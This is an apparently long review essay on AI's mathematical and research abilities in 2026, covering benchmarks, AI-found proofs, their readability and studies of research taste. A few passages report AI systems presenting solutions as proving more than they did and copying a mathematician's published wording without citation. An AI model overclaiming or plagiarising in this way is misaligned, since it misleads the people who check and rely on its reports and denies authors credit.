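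*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. They first had the contributors try several public models on each problem for up to 30 minutes. They dropped two problems because the answer followed quickly from existing papers. The models had failed on all ten that remained. Four systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams, then had 24 hours to solve those ten without human help. A harness is a program that calls public models many times and checks their work.

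Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor corrections, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a score of 70%, because the total combines the successes of four systems. Howlett credits the best single system, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, with solving six or seven problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five. A few proofs were borderline.

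How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems would solve it. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on his problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be. That question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it for about four. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof, and several of the solutions borrowed his wording without citing him, in places line by line. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that the systems do best when a problem resembles results already in the literature. But one system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation by a new route, which impressed the referees.

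The third round, in October, used ten new problems with somewhat longer solutions. It also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, because someone has to read each one. First Proof (2026) reports that the ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness solved nine of the ten problems and that Astra, used directly, solved seven. Together, the five systems solved all ten. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Astra's run cost $36, or about $5 per correct proof, and the harness cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct proof.

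### How low rates fit with famous proofs

The tests differ in so many ways that their scores can't be averaged.

| Test | Problems | Who or what checks | Limit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open conjectures | Lean | $300 and 72 hours each | Astra, 2 of 68 |
| FrontierMath Open Problems | 50 open problems | A program for each problem | Four tries of a million tokens each | No percentage published |
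| OpenProblemBench | 82 open problems | Four AI models | 12 hours each | Astra, 14.0% on average |
| First Proof, second round | 10 solved but unpublished | Expert referees | 24 hours in total | Academic harness, 6 or 7 of 10 |
| First Proof, third round | 10 solved but unpublished | Expert referees | 24 hours in total | Academic harness, 9 of 10 |
| TCS-Bench | 300 published theorems | AI grader | Varied by system | Google's Colosseum, 71% |

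Within about a month, Astra solved seven of the ten unpublished research problems in First Proof for about $5 each and two of 68 Erdős problems from Bloom's list for about $10,200 each. Much of the difference comes from the problems. A mathematician had already found a proof of at most 12 pages for each First Proof problem. Many mathematicians had failed to solve the problems on Bloom's list, and nobody knew whether any of them had a short solution.

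A company can solve many problems even with a 3% success rate, because attempts are cheap, as long as it can also recognise the successes cheaply. At $10,200 each, the 377 results that OpenAI released in October would have cost about $3.8 million, which isn't much for a company of its size. The real figure could be quite different, since not all those problems were as hard as Bloom's and OpenAI used its own internal models.

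That condition holds for proofs in Lean, where a computer can discard the failures, but not for ordinary written proofs. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of First Proof's organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". At OpenProblemBench's rate of 14%, a mathematician would have to read about seven of Astra's solutions to find a complete one, unless the model labels the incomplete ones. Astra did this fairly well. Depending on the judge, between none and seven of its 82 solutions were presented as proving more than they did. For GLM-5.3-Flash the count was between 25 and 76.

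Companies also have models that outsiders can't test, and they can spend much more than $300 on a problem. Their staff can steer the work or switch to an easier target. In August, Claude made news by proving a weaker result about the zeros of the zeta function instead of the Riemann hypothesis, which it had failed to prove. That proof took about six weeks with an expert who repeatedly chose the direction. A benchmark on the Riemann hypothesis would have recorded only the failure, and a test that allows 72 hours and no human help would have missed the weaker result too.

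## Do AI proofs contain new ideas, and can people understand them?

A test that marks a proof right or wrong doesn't measure whether the proof contains a new idea or whether anyone learns from it, and mathematicians care about both. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. A few years later Évariste Galois worked out exactly which equations do have such a formula by studying the symmetries of their solutions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

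### The hunt for elliptic curves of high rank

Number theorists want to know how many solutions an elliptic curve has in fractions. For example, the curve y² = x³ + 17 has the solution x = −2, y = 3, because −8 + 17 = 9. The straight line that touches the curve at that point crosses it again at x = 8, y = 23, which is another solution, since 512 + 17 = 529 = 23². Drawing more lines through known solutions and flipping the sign of y produces endless new solutions, but never x = 2, y = 5, which is also a solution. If we add that point as a second starting point, the same procedure reaches every fractional solution. For example, the line through the two starting points crosses the curve again at x = 1/4, y = 33/8. This curve needs two starting points, so its rank is 2.

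High ranks are rare. One well-established catalogue lists hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 and only 19 of rank 5, according to Quanta Magazine. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and 18 years passed before he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Mathematicians say "at least" because a computer can easily check that 29 solutions are independent, but proving there isn't a 30th is much harder.

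The AI-aided searches that raised the record to at least 32 independent solutions this autumn still used Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a surface into elliptic curves. Nearly every curve from Elkies's surface has a good number of independent solutions, and searchers look for the rare curve with many more. For a long time this was the only surface that helped. Starting in August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who works on microchips at Samsung, found several others that work about as well. These new surfaces are a real advance over searching the old one harder, but searchers use them in the same way.

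Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding curves of higher rank can't settle the question. If someone found a curve of rank 33, the limit could still be 33 or 1,000, or there could be no limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the three curves of rank at least 32, thinks the question needs "some kind of genuine new idea". After the curves of rank 30 and 31 appeared, Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes half expected a new record every week, thinking someone might be advertising an unpublished method for reaching any rank. That didn't happen, and Combes concluded that neither people nor computers have even a hint of such a method.

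An AI-assisted search of 10¹⁹ curves has produced records but no theory. Human number theorists haven't found a theory either, which makes the result weaker evidence about AI.

### Does AI only recombine?

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi divided AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques to problems where no expert had thought of using them. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture drew on algebraic number theory, and Schneier and Rafi think an expert in that field who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most people working on the problem believed the conjecture, and experts in algebraic number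 theory had no particular reason to take it up.

Schneier and Rafi had not yet seen an AI system develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but they guessed that AI would overcome this limit "sooner rather than later". The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that same month that the company's own model, Astra, also "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

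The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test, because many people expected a proof to require a deep new insight. Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, five weeks before the proof, he said that AI still couldn't make progress on the problem and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The neuroscientist Tony Zador recounts both remarks in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof required a new type of mathematics.

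Zador's explanation is that AI can search every field at once. To test this on the Riemann proof, Zador used Claude to map it alongside four other proofs that exist in Lean, which were OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three human proofs, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The map divides mathematics into 35 fields, based on about 30,000 highly cited papers, and assigns each step of a proof to a field. One measure is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step lies in the same field and 12 if the steps are spread evenly over 12. The other is the share of links between steps that join different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 effective fields and 29% of links.

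This is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. Five proofs is a small sample, and only two of them came from AI. The program sorted steps by the names of files and results, more roughly for two of the proofs. A very long proof also has more opportunities to draw on other fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, gives most of these warnings himself.

Even if the map is accurate, breadth doesn't show that a proof lacks new ideas. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing a link between elliptic curves and a family of functions that looks unrelated, and mathematicians consider that link one of the deepest ideas of the last century. In March, Tao named a new connection as one of two things the problem might need. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through far more moves than a person could. But "brute force"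 seems like the wrong term for Claude's approach, because Deep Blue searched a tree of legal moves, while Claude chose among mathematical ideas after Levent Alpöge picked the initial direction.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence that AI can invent something. Proofs of this kind often need a way to write down a choice so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols, even if some are wrong. The best-known method, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the choice. A choice among three options has eight such questions, and a choice among 20 has more than a million. The short code records only some of these answers.

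Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked towards a proof for years, read the paper on the night of its release. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published some of the texts she sent him. She wrote that the proof uses neither the long code nor the short code, but "a completely new bizarre code" with "some crazy recursive construction". These were first impressions of a paper that, as Aaronson noted, apparently no human had yet understood, but few people are better placed to tell whether a construction is new. Moshkovitz also suspects that a more natural proof exists, using a different code.

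A new construction is a smaller advance than a new theory, and it takes time to find out whether it will lead to one. One sign is whether it helps solve other problems. Astra's construction for Erdős's problem 1 solved a related problem within a month. According to McBurnett, within ten days the company Axiom had also extended the method of the Riemann proof to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, though so far the extension depends on three published theorems.

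Alpöge himself drew a different lesson from the Riemann proof, that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. "Any real difficulty", he wrote, is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". On 7 December he published a list of further results in number theory, including the abc conjecture, and wrote that he and a colleague had proved them by working "heavily heavily" with Claude. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It implies that c can exceed the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers, but is rarely much larger. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, those primes are 2 and 3, and 9 exceeds their product, 6.

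In a post quoted in Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026), Alpöge wrote of the method that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition." As of August, Schneier and Rafi had not seen AI do this sort of work. Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT, said that if the results hold up, AI has moved on to inventing concepts that solve whole families of problems at once.

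As of 8 December, though, Alpöge had released only the statements. The Lean files contain the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt expected the proofs to follow shortly. It is also unclear whether Alpöge, the colleague or Claude found the definition. Alpöge wrote that the German mathematician Peter Scholze and collaborators had certainly reached some of the results first. So this may turn out to be the first important concept that an AI system helped to invent, or one that people invented while using AI.

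Some mathematicians never expected the distinction between solving and inventing to last. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicted in July that AI would soon propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Matt Baker went further in September in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, arguing that the evidence "points decisively away from" some colleagues' belief that human creativity is special and can't be mechanised.

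I think Baker is right that nobody has identified a barrier. But "decisively" was too strong in September, when almost all the evidence was solved problems. In the same post, Baker says mathematicians do more than solve problems, including finding good definitions and creating theories, and the results available then gave little evidence about either.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

Volunteers used Kevin Buzzard's four questions to check the Riemann proof. Soon afterwards, in an interview that McBurnett quotes, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Lean had confirmed the proof, but that doesn't show which facts about prime numbers force the zeros onto the line.

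Several people began to work this out within days. Michael Rubinstein directed Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex in writing a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from the proof's central bound on a weighted sum over primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to produce a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. Readers of either can follow the outline, but still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

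Part of the difficulty was avoidable. Landymore reports that Alpöge admitted he had let the proof grow because he finds big numbers funny, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The shortened rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues also comes in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, or about 1,000 pages of prose at the original's ratio of lines to pages. That is still very long, but people have written and refereed proofs of about that length.

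AI's writing is a more serious problem. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It mentioned earlier results without discussing why they applied despite known impossibility theorems, and many of its citations were irrelevant. When she asked Astra what one component of the proof achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. According to Tao, AI-written mathematics has nearly flawless grammar but often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through, or even obscures, the new ones.

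People can understand some AI proofs, although not the ones that have settled the most famous problems. Physics World describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. They had always started from Erdős's own probabilistic formulation, but the model took a different route and reached a correct proof in less than a page.

### The case for digesting proofs

Tao thinks mathematicians have valued the wrong stage of their work. When he tried to write down what they want from problem-solving, he kept having to add to the goal "solve as many problems as possible." The solutions must also be correct and clearly explained, and other mathematicians must absorb and use them. Finally, the important ones should enter the textbooks, a stage Tao calls canonicalization, which includes replacing a result's first proof with the right one. He considers this stage the most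 valuable and the one AI tools can do least to speed up.

AI has made proofs abundant, but the later stages still depend on volunteers' time, so unread proofs pile up. In a lecture reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao gave a practical reason to clear the backlog. Engineers and physicists won't search through recent research papers, but they use a result once it has reached the textbooks. AI systems depend on the same process, since their training data contains theories that people spent centuries simplifying.

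Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. A human author's awkward remark or unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. As a young man, Tao was frustrated by the papers of Jean Bourgain, a famously terse analyst, and learned Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through them. So readers can learn a lot from proofs that are hard to read. But Bourgain's difficult passages presumably reflected how he thought, and it's less clear what a reader learns from the confusing parts of an AI proof.

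In another passage, which Baker quotes, Tao argues that most problems in pure mathematics matter mainly because working on them develops the field. If AI alone solves one too early, the result could then be a net loss. In the weeks after the Riemann proof, many people were drawn into studying the mathematics behind it, which is mild evidence against that. It's too early to know how the proof affected the research that people would otherwise have done on the hypothesis, which might have taken decades.

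Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect the way mathematicians are rewarded to change. They compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money and is visited by strangers who can make gold from other metals, according to McBurnett. They argue that once theorems are easy to produce, mathematicians should earn credit for explaining, teaching and judging. AI can help with some of that work too. About ninety people and their coding agents wrote out in Lean Alessandro Masullo's rival 940-page attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

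### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians need more from a proof than correctness. They say proofs have historically been arguments that people can grasp and pass on to each other. In principle, a mathematician can go through such a proof alone, so it can justify a belief without relying on anyone's word. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians find by reading and discussing the proofs. On this view, the 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof in the full sense, because people cannot grasp them and pass them on in this way.

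The argument is strongest about the purpose of mathematics. Oded Goldreich, a computer scientist, similarly distinguishes what machines can prove from what people can understand in *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, and considers human understanding the real issue. Weatherall and Wolfson reach a compatible conclusion in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that a proof's correctness, in the sense that one could write it out in a formal system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to have value as a source of knowledge.

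It is weaker as a claim about justification. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own machines, so they didn't have to take Alpöge's word for it. They did have to trust Lean and their computers, but a mathematician who cites a theorem from another field has to trust other people, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either. Masullo's proof was wrong even though it was written for human readers, and Alpöge's correct proof was almost unreadable.

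Long before language models, mathematicians had also accepted a proof that nobody could fully check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. The proof relied on a computer to check many separate cases. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, twelve referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published it in 2005.

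The reverse case is Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, announced in 2012. Leading mathematicians said it had a gap, and the dispute continues. Neither side had a computer check of every step. When few people can follow an argument, a Lean proof is more useful than a written one, at least for deciding whether the result is true.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these points. It suggests that proof became central because it was the only scalable way to check an intuition, and that proof was never the source of mathematics' value. If so, Lean has taken over the checking, and people can ask for understanding separately. A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough for the hundreds of theorems that assume it, but someone who wanted to adapt its method to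 another problem would need to understand it.

The demand for intelligibility mostly changes what counts as success rather than revealing a limit of AI. Before 2026, a mathematician who asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been glad to get one that passed every check, and wouldn't have expected it to come without an explanation. It is reasonable to raise the standard once the old one proves too easy to meet, but whether a proof meets the new one depends partly on people. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete. An AI system can't meet that condition alone, however good its mathematics, because a person has to learn the proof well enough to explain it.

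It is also hard to say when the condition has been met, because philosophers disagree about what understanding a proof is, as Boston Review notes. For some it means being able to reconstruct the plan behind the proof, and for others having the abilities needed to reason successfully with it. By the second standard, Axiom's extension of the Riemann method is already some evidence of understanding, although it is unclear how much of that understanding belongs to people.

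Explanation does look like a limit of current AI. Models that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture should be able to identify which step is new, but so far they do this badly. Their writing may well improve, and the quick rewriting of the Riemann proof suggests that much of what makes AI proofs unreadable can be removed.

Whether people could then keep up is uncertain. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* is optimistic, because abstraction has always let people compress what they know. Universities now teach undergraduates general relativity, which took some of the best scientists many years to develop. Readers might not follow every step of a compressed proof, just as people don't check a computer's multiplication. Zador similarly suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. But logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s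 that some short statements have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system. If that were true of the Riemann hypothesis, its proofs would be hard to understand because of their length, and better writing couldn't fix that.

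## Can AI choose questions worth asking?

People posed nearly all the problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Erdős's problem 1, for example, kept mathematicians busy for 95 years. Researchers call the ability to pick such questions research taste, meaning judgement about which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing. They have to use it before anyone knows the outcome. Problem-solving benchmarks don't test this judgement or show whether a system would have thought of the questions itself, because the people who build the benchmarks choose the questions. Bloom, for instance, used his own taste to pick the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

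Finding the right statement can be harder than proving it. Someone who adds up the odd numbers and gets 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 may guess that every such total is a square. The proof takes one line, because n² plus the next odd number, 2n + 1, is (n + 1)². The harder part was noticing that the totals were worth looking at. In a September interview (Li and Litt, 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called some AI results impressive, including the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, but argued that solving problems is only one part of mathematics. He thought that models still struggled to identify the right questions. The interview took place before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that proof also answered a question that a person had posed.

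### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

In the largest study of AI research ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. A model first extracted each paper's central puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background whose wording came too close to the paper's hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

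Each author rated five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings. There was only about one participant for every 18 papers, but the participants resembled the other authors on every characteristic Bao and colleagues could check.

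The 19 models that answer without first writing out their reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, while the seven reasoning models proposed hypotheses as varied as the authors' own. Most leading models now reason before answering, so this lack of variety may matter less than it did.

Even with reasoning, the models also rarely proposed substantive null hypotheses. These predict no effect where people would expect one, for example that a drug known to lower blood pressure does not prevent strokes. Authors proposed such hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Giving the models more of the paper or access to the web did not close the gap.

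Bao and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the training data, because scientists publish positive findings much more readily than negative ones. Training models to please their users is a less likely cause, since models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with judgement, because an author who predicts no effect may already have seen preliminary results that the models lacked.

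Social scientists also rated AI hypotheses lower than scientists in other fields did for novelty, feasibility and probability, although the differences were small on a nine-point scale. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse where several theories compete, which fits the pattern but is hard to test. They found little support for two other explanations, that the models had seen too little social science and that their hypotheses were obvious. Social science was well covered in a sample of training text, and raters should have judged obvious hypotheses likely to be true, but they did not. Scientists in medicine were the most willing to pursue AI ideas, while the reluctance in social science came mostly from senior researchers.

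How probable a hypothesis seemed influenced the scientists' willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as how novel it seemed. They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue AI hypotheses that both groups rated equally highly. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the study can't separate dislike of an idea from dislike of its source.

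Bao and colleagues then asked whether AI models could replace the scientists as judges. They tried three models, all from 2025, and none had a correlation with the scientists above 0.35 on any of the four ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models gave almost everything a moderately good mark. The models also preferred AI's ideas. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own 4.36.

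Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model with 14 billion parameters, did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. On pairs it had not seen, the version for biology was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

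The trained model agreed with scientists slightly more than reviewers agree with each other. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers judged finished papers as a whole, while the scientists judged short hypotheses on one quality at a time. The result is still good evidence that the models' weak judgement came at least partly from a lack of suitable training data.

### Comparing AI ideas with what researchers did next

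Another way to measure taste is to compare AI proposals with the research that a community chose to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. A model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, giving more weight to rarer kinds of agreement.

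By this measure, human papers covered only 10.5% to 13.9% of one another's ideas, depending on the area. The AI proposals scored about 18% as high as human papers on ideas and 26% as high on cited literature. They often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same approaches. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not raise the scores much.

Zhong and colleagues had experts compare the proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that most of them were weaker ideas rather than good ones that everyone had missed.

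The 18% figure probably understates the models' taste. People who published in 2026 had often begun the work in 2025, and they could draw on talks, colleagues and failed experiments that no agent could look up. The six models also included cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

Citations are a more common measure. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that ideas from AI agents scored 21.3% lower on expected impact than human papers that built on the same earlier work. The difference was significant in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. The study estimated an idea's expected impact from the citations of similar papers. This is a rough guide, since the same method's estimates for human papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with the citations those papers received.

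Citations may measure the wrong thing. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citations reflect the visibility of an author or laboratory more than the quality of the research. They instead paired next steps recommended in 19 recent machine learning papers with plausible ones from similar papers, and showed each of the 80 pairs to eight models in both orders. The models chose the original paper's next step both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs. In a small pilot, ten people chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the results aren't directly comparable.

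A program with no judgement, which always picked the option worded most like the paper, would have beaten all of them by matching the authors' choices 80% of the time. Authors naturally recommend next steps that resemble the work they have just done, so agreeing with them is a doubtful sign of good taste. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct answers.

### Recognising that nobody has studied a question

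Before deciding whether a question is worth pursuing, a researcher usually wants to know whether somebody has already answered it. Zyskind (*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a question is still open, using 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and the search tool did not return them, so the right answer was always that the question was open.

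Zyskind asked the models about each question in two ways. In the first, a researcher about to start a project asked whether anyone had studied it. In the second, the model was given the papers it had found for its first answer and had to reply yes or no. Two other models then classified the answers to the first version. An answer counted as plain only if it described the question as unstudied and its account of earlier work was consistent with that.

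| System | Judged the question unstudied when made to choose | Stated this plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

A model that called every question unstudied would have scored 100% in the first column. Zyskind ruled out that explanation with a second set that mixed studied and unstudied questions, on which Astra's yes-or-no judgements were 96% accurate. The models were also much more direct about old questions than new ones, plainly reporting the answer 88% to 100% of the time when it was in the literature.

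The trouble seems to come from closely related papers. One question was whether a model can predict what a person will reveal when talking to others from only a few of that person's earlier privacy choices. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had already substantially studied this question, and cited a paper that tested different privacy settings with much more history for each user. When Sol read that paper separately, it recognised the differences. Across the 40 questions, the models claimed 43 times that a paper came close to answering the question. Thirty-four of these claims were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of them when they checked the papers one at a time.

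More capable models had larger gaps between judgement and answer. They know more of the literature, so they can always think of something similar, but Zyskind found that this didn't fully explain the larger gaps.

A program placed the model's yes-or-no judgement at the start of a standard answer, followed by the model's own check of what the closest paper had left unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Asking models to begin with their judgement helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound half-solved.

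It is unclear how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had other models read the answers and advise the researcher, and they recommended dropping the project in only one of 240 cases. After a hedged answer, the models recommended explaining what was new much more often, which is reasonable advice for most projects. Real researchers might react differently, and a discouraged student might drop a project that a model would advise continuing.

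An open question may also not be worth answering, since many stay open because they are dull. Zyskind tested whether models could judge this too, using research ideas that conference reviewers had graded for novelty. When reviewers had graded one idea high and another low, the models' own grades put them in the right order about 68% of the time. That is better than guessing, but far below the models' accuracy on whether a question had been studied.

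### New claims in theoretical computer science

In theoretical computer science, a new question often takes the form of a claim to be proved. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to produce such claims. One agent read 16 theorems from recent conference papers and proposed a new objective. A second wrote it in Lean, with up to three rounds of corrections, and a third discarded claims it rated as not novel enough. The system produced 64 claims, which human experts checked for novelty and value. Six passed this review and were proved in Lean.

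Most of the claims failed because the experts found them not new or valuable enough. The system could usually prove the claims the experts approved. An AI agent had already screened all 64 claims for novelty and let them through, which fits what Bao and colleagues found about AI judges.

Six out of 64 is hard to interpret because researchers also discard most of their early ideas, and nobody counted how many of 64 first ideas from a group of computer scientists would have passed the same review. Requiring every claim to be easy to write in Lean probably ruled out some of the more interesting ones, since new areas of theory often need definitions that Lean's library lacks. Astra, released after GPT-5.6 Sol, might do better.

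Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested how well models turn a claim into an exact statement, which is part of finding the right question. They asked models to write 143 theorems from papers accepted in 2025 and 2026 in Lean. The best model, Claude Opus 5, produced a statement provably equivalent to the experts' version for 11.2% of them. Given the experts' statements, it proved 28.7% of the theorems within eight attempts. The 11.2% figure may be too low, because a correct translation counted as a failure if a program couldn't prove the two statements equivalent.

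### Choosing the next experiment

Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and results come back quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two. The study used eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data, and recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each expert or model chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, so programming skill did not affect the results.

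Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialised chip. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's score at about one-thirtieth of the cost, and the expert used 2.3 times as much computing time. With only eight tasks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. It is clearer that the ratio for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback. A researcher working on such tasks learns within hours whether an experiment was a good idea, while a doctoral student may wait years to learn whether a thesis topic was.

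Models have done less well when they also choose the question. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that might lead to further research. Separate agents attempted all 415 proposals, including those the models had ranked last. A panel of AI judges found 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way the panel thought few researchers would suggest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the less obvious experiments.

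The models tended to have the same ideas. About 44% of the proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, the four stronger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether working alone or in teams. Kanke also had each model rank its own five proposals. The top-ranked proposal was the panel's favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model had written first.

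The AI panel is a weakness of the study, but the panel could see the results of each experiment, unlike the judges in Bao and colleagues' study. AI companies also seem reluctant to let AI make this kind of choice. Kanke cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

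### Human advantage, missing data, or matter of preference

The mathematician Mark Braverman thinks that part of choosing questions will always be up to people. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that most theorems have no practical use and matter because mathematicians care about them. AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to us". On this view, mathematicians are free to change what they reward once proofs become easy to produce.

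Braverman is right that no test could prove a community wrong about what it finds interesting. That gives people the final say over which mathematics to value, but it doesn't mean they will be better at thinking of questions. A model could propose questions that mathematicians prefer, by their own standards, to the ones they came up with. The argument is also weaker outside pure mathematics. For example, whether a question about a drug was worth asking depends partly on what happens to patients.

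There is a stronger case that models lack the right training data. Bao and colleagues collected expert ratings of research ideas on a larger scale than anyone had before, and a small model trained on them outperformed much larger general models. TasteVal suggests something similar about choosing experiments, since models do well on the kind of task where developers can easily score the outcome and train on it. If this is right, some of what people call taste will stop being a human advantage once companies pay for enough ratings.

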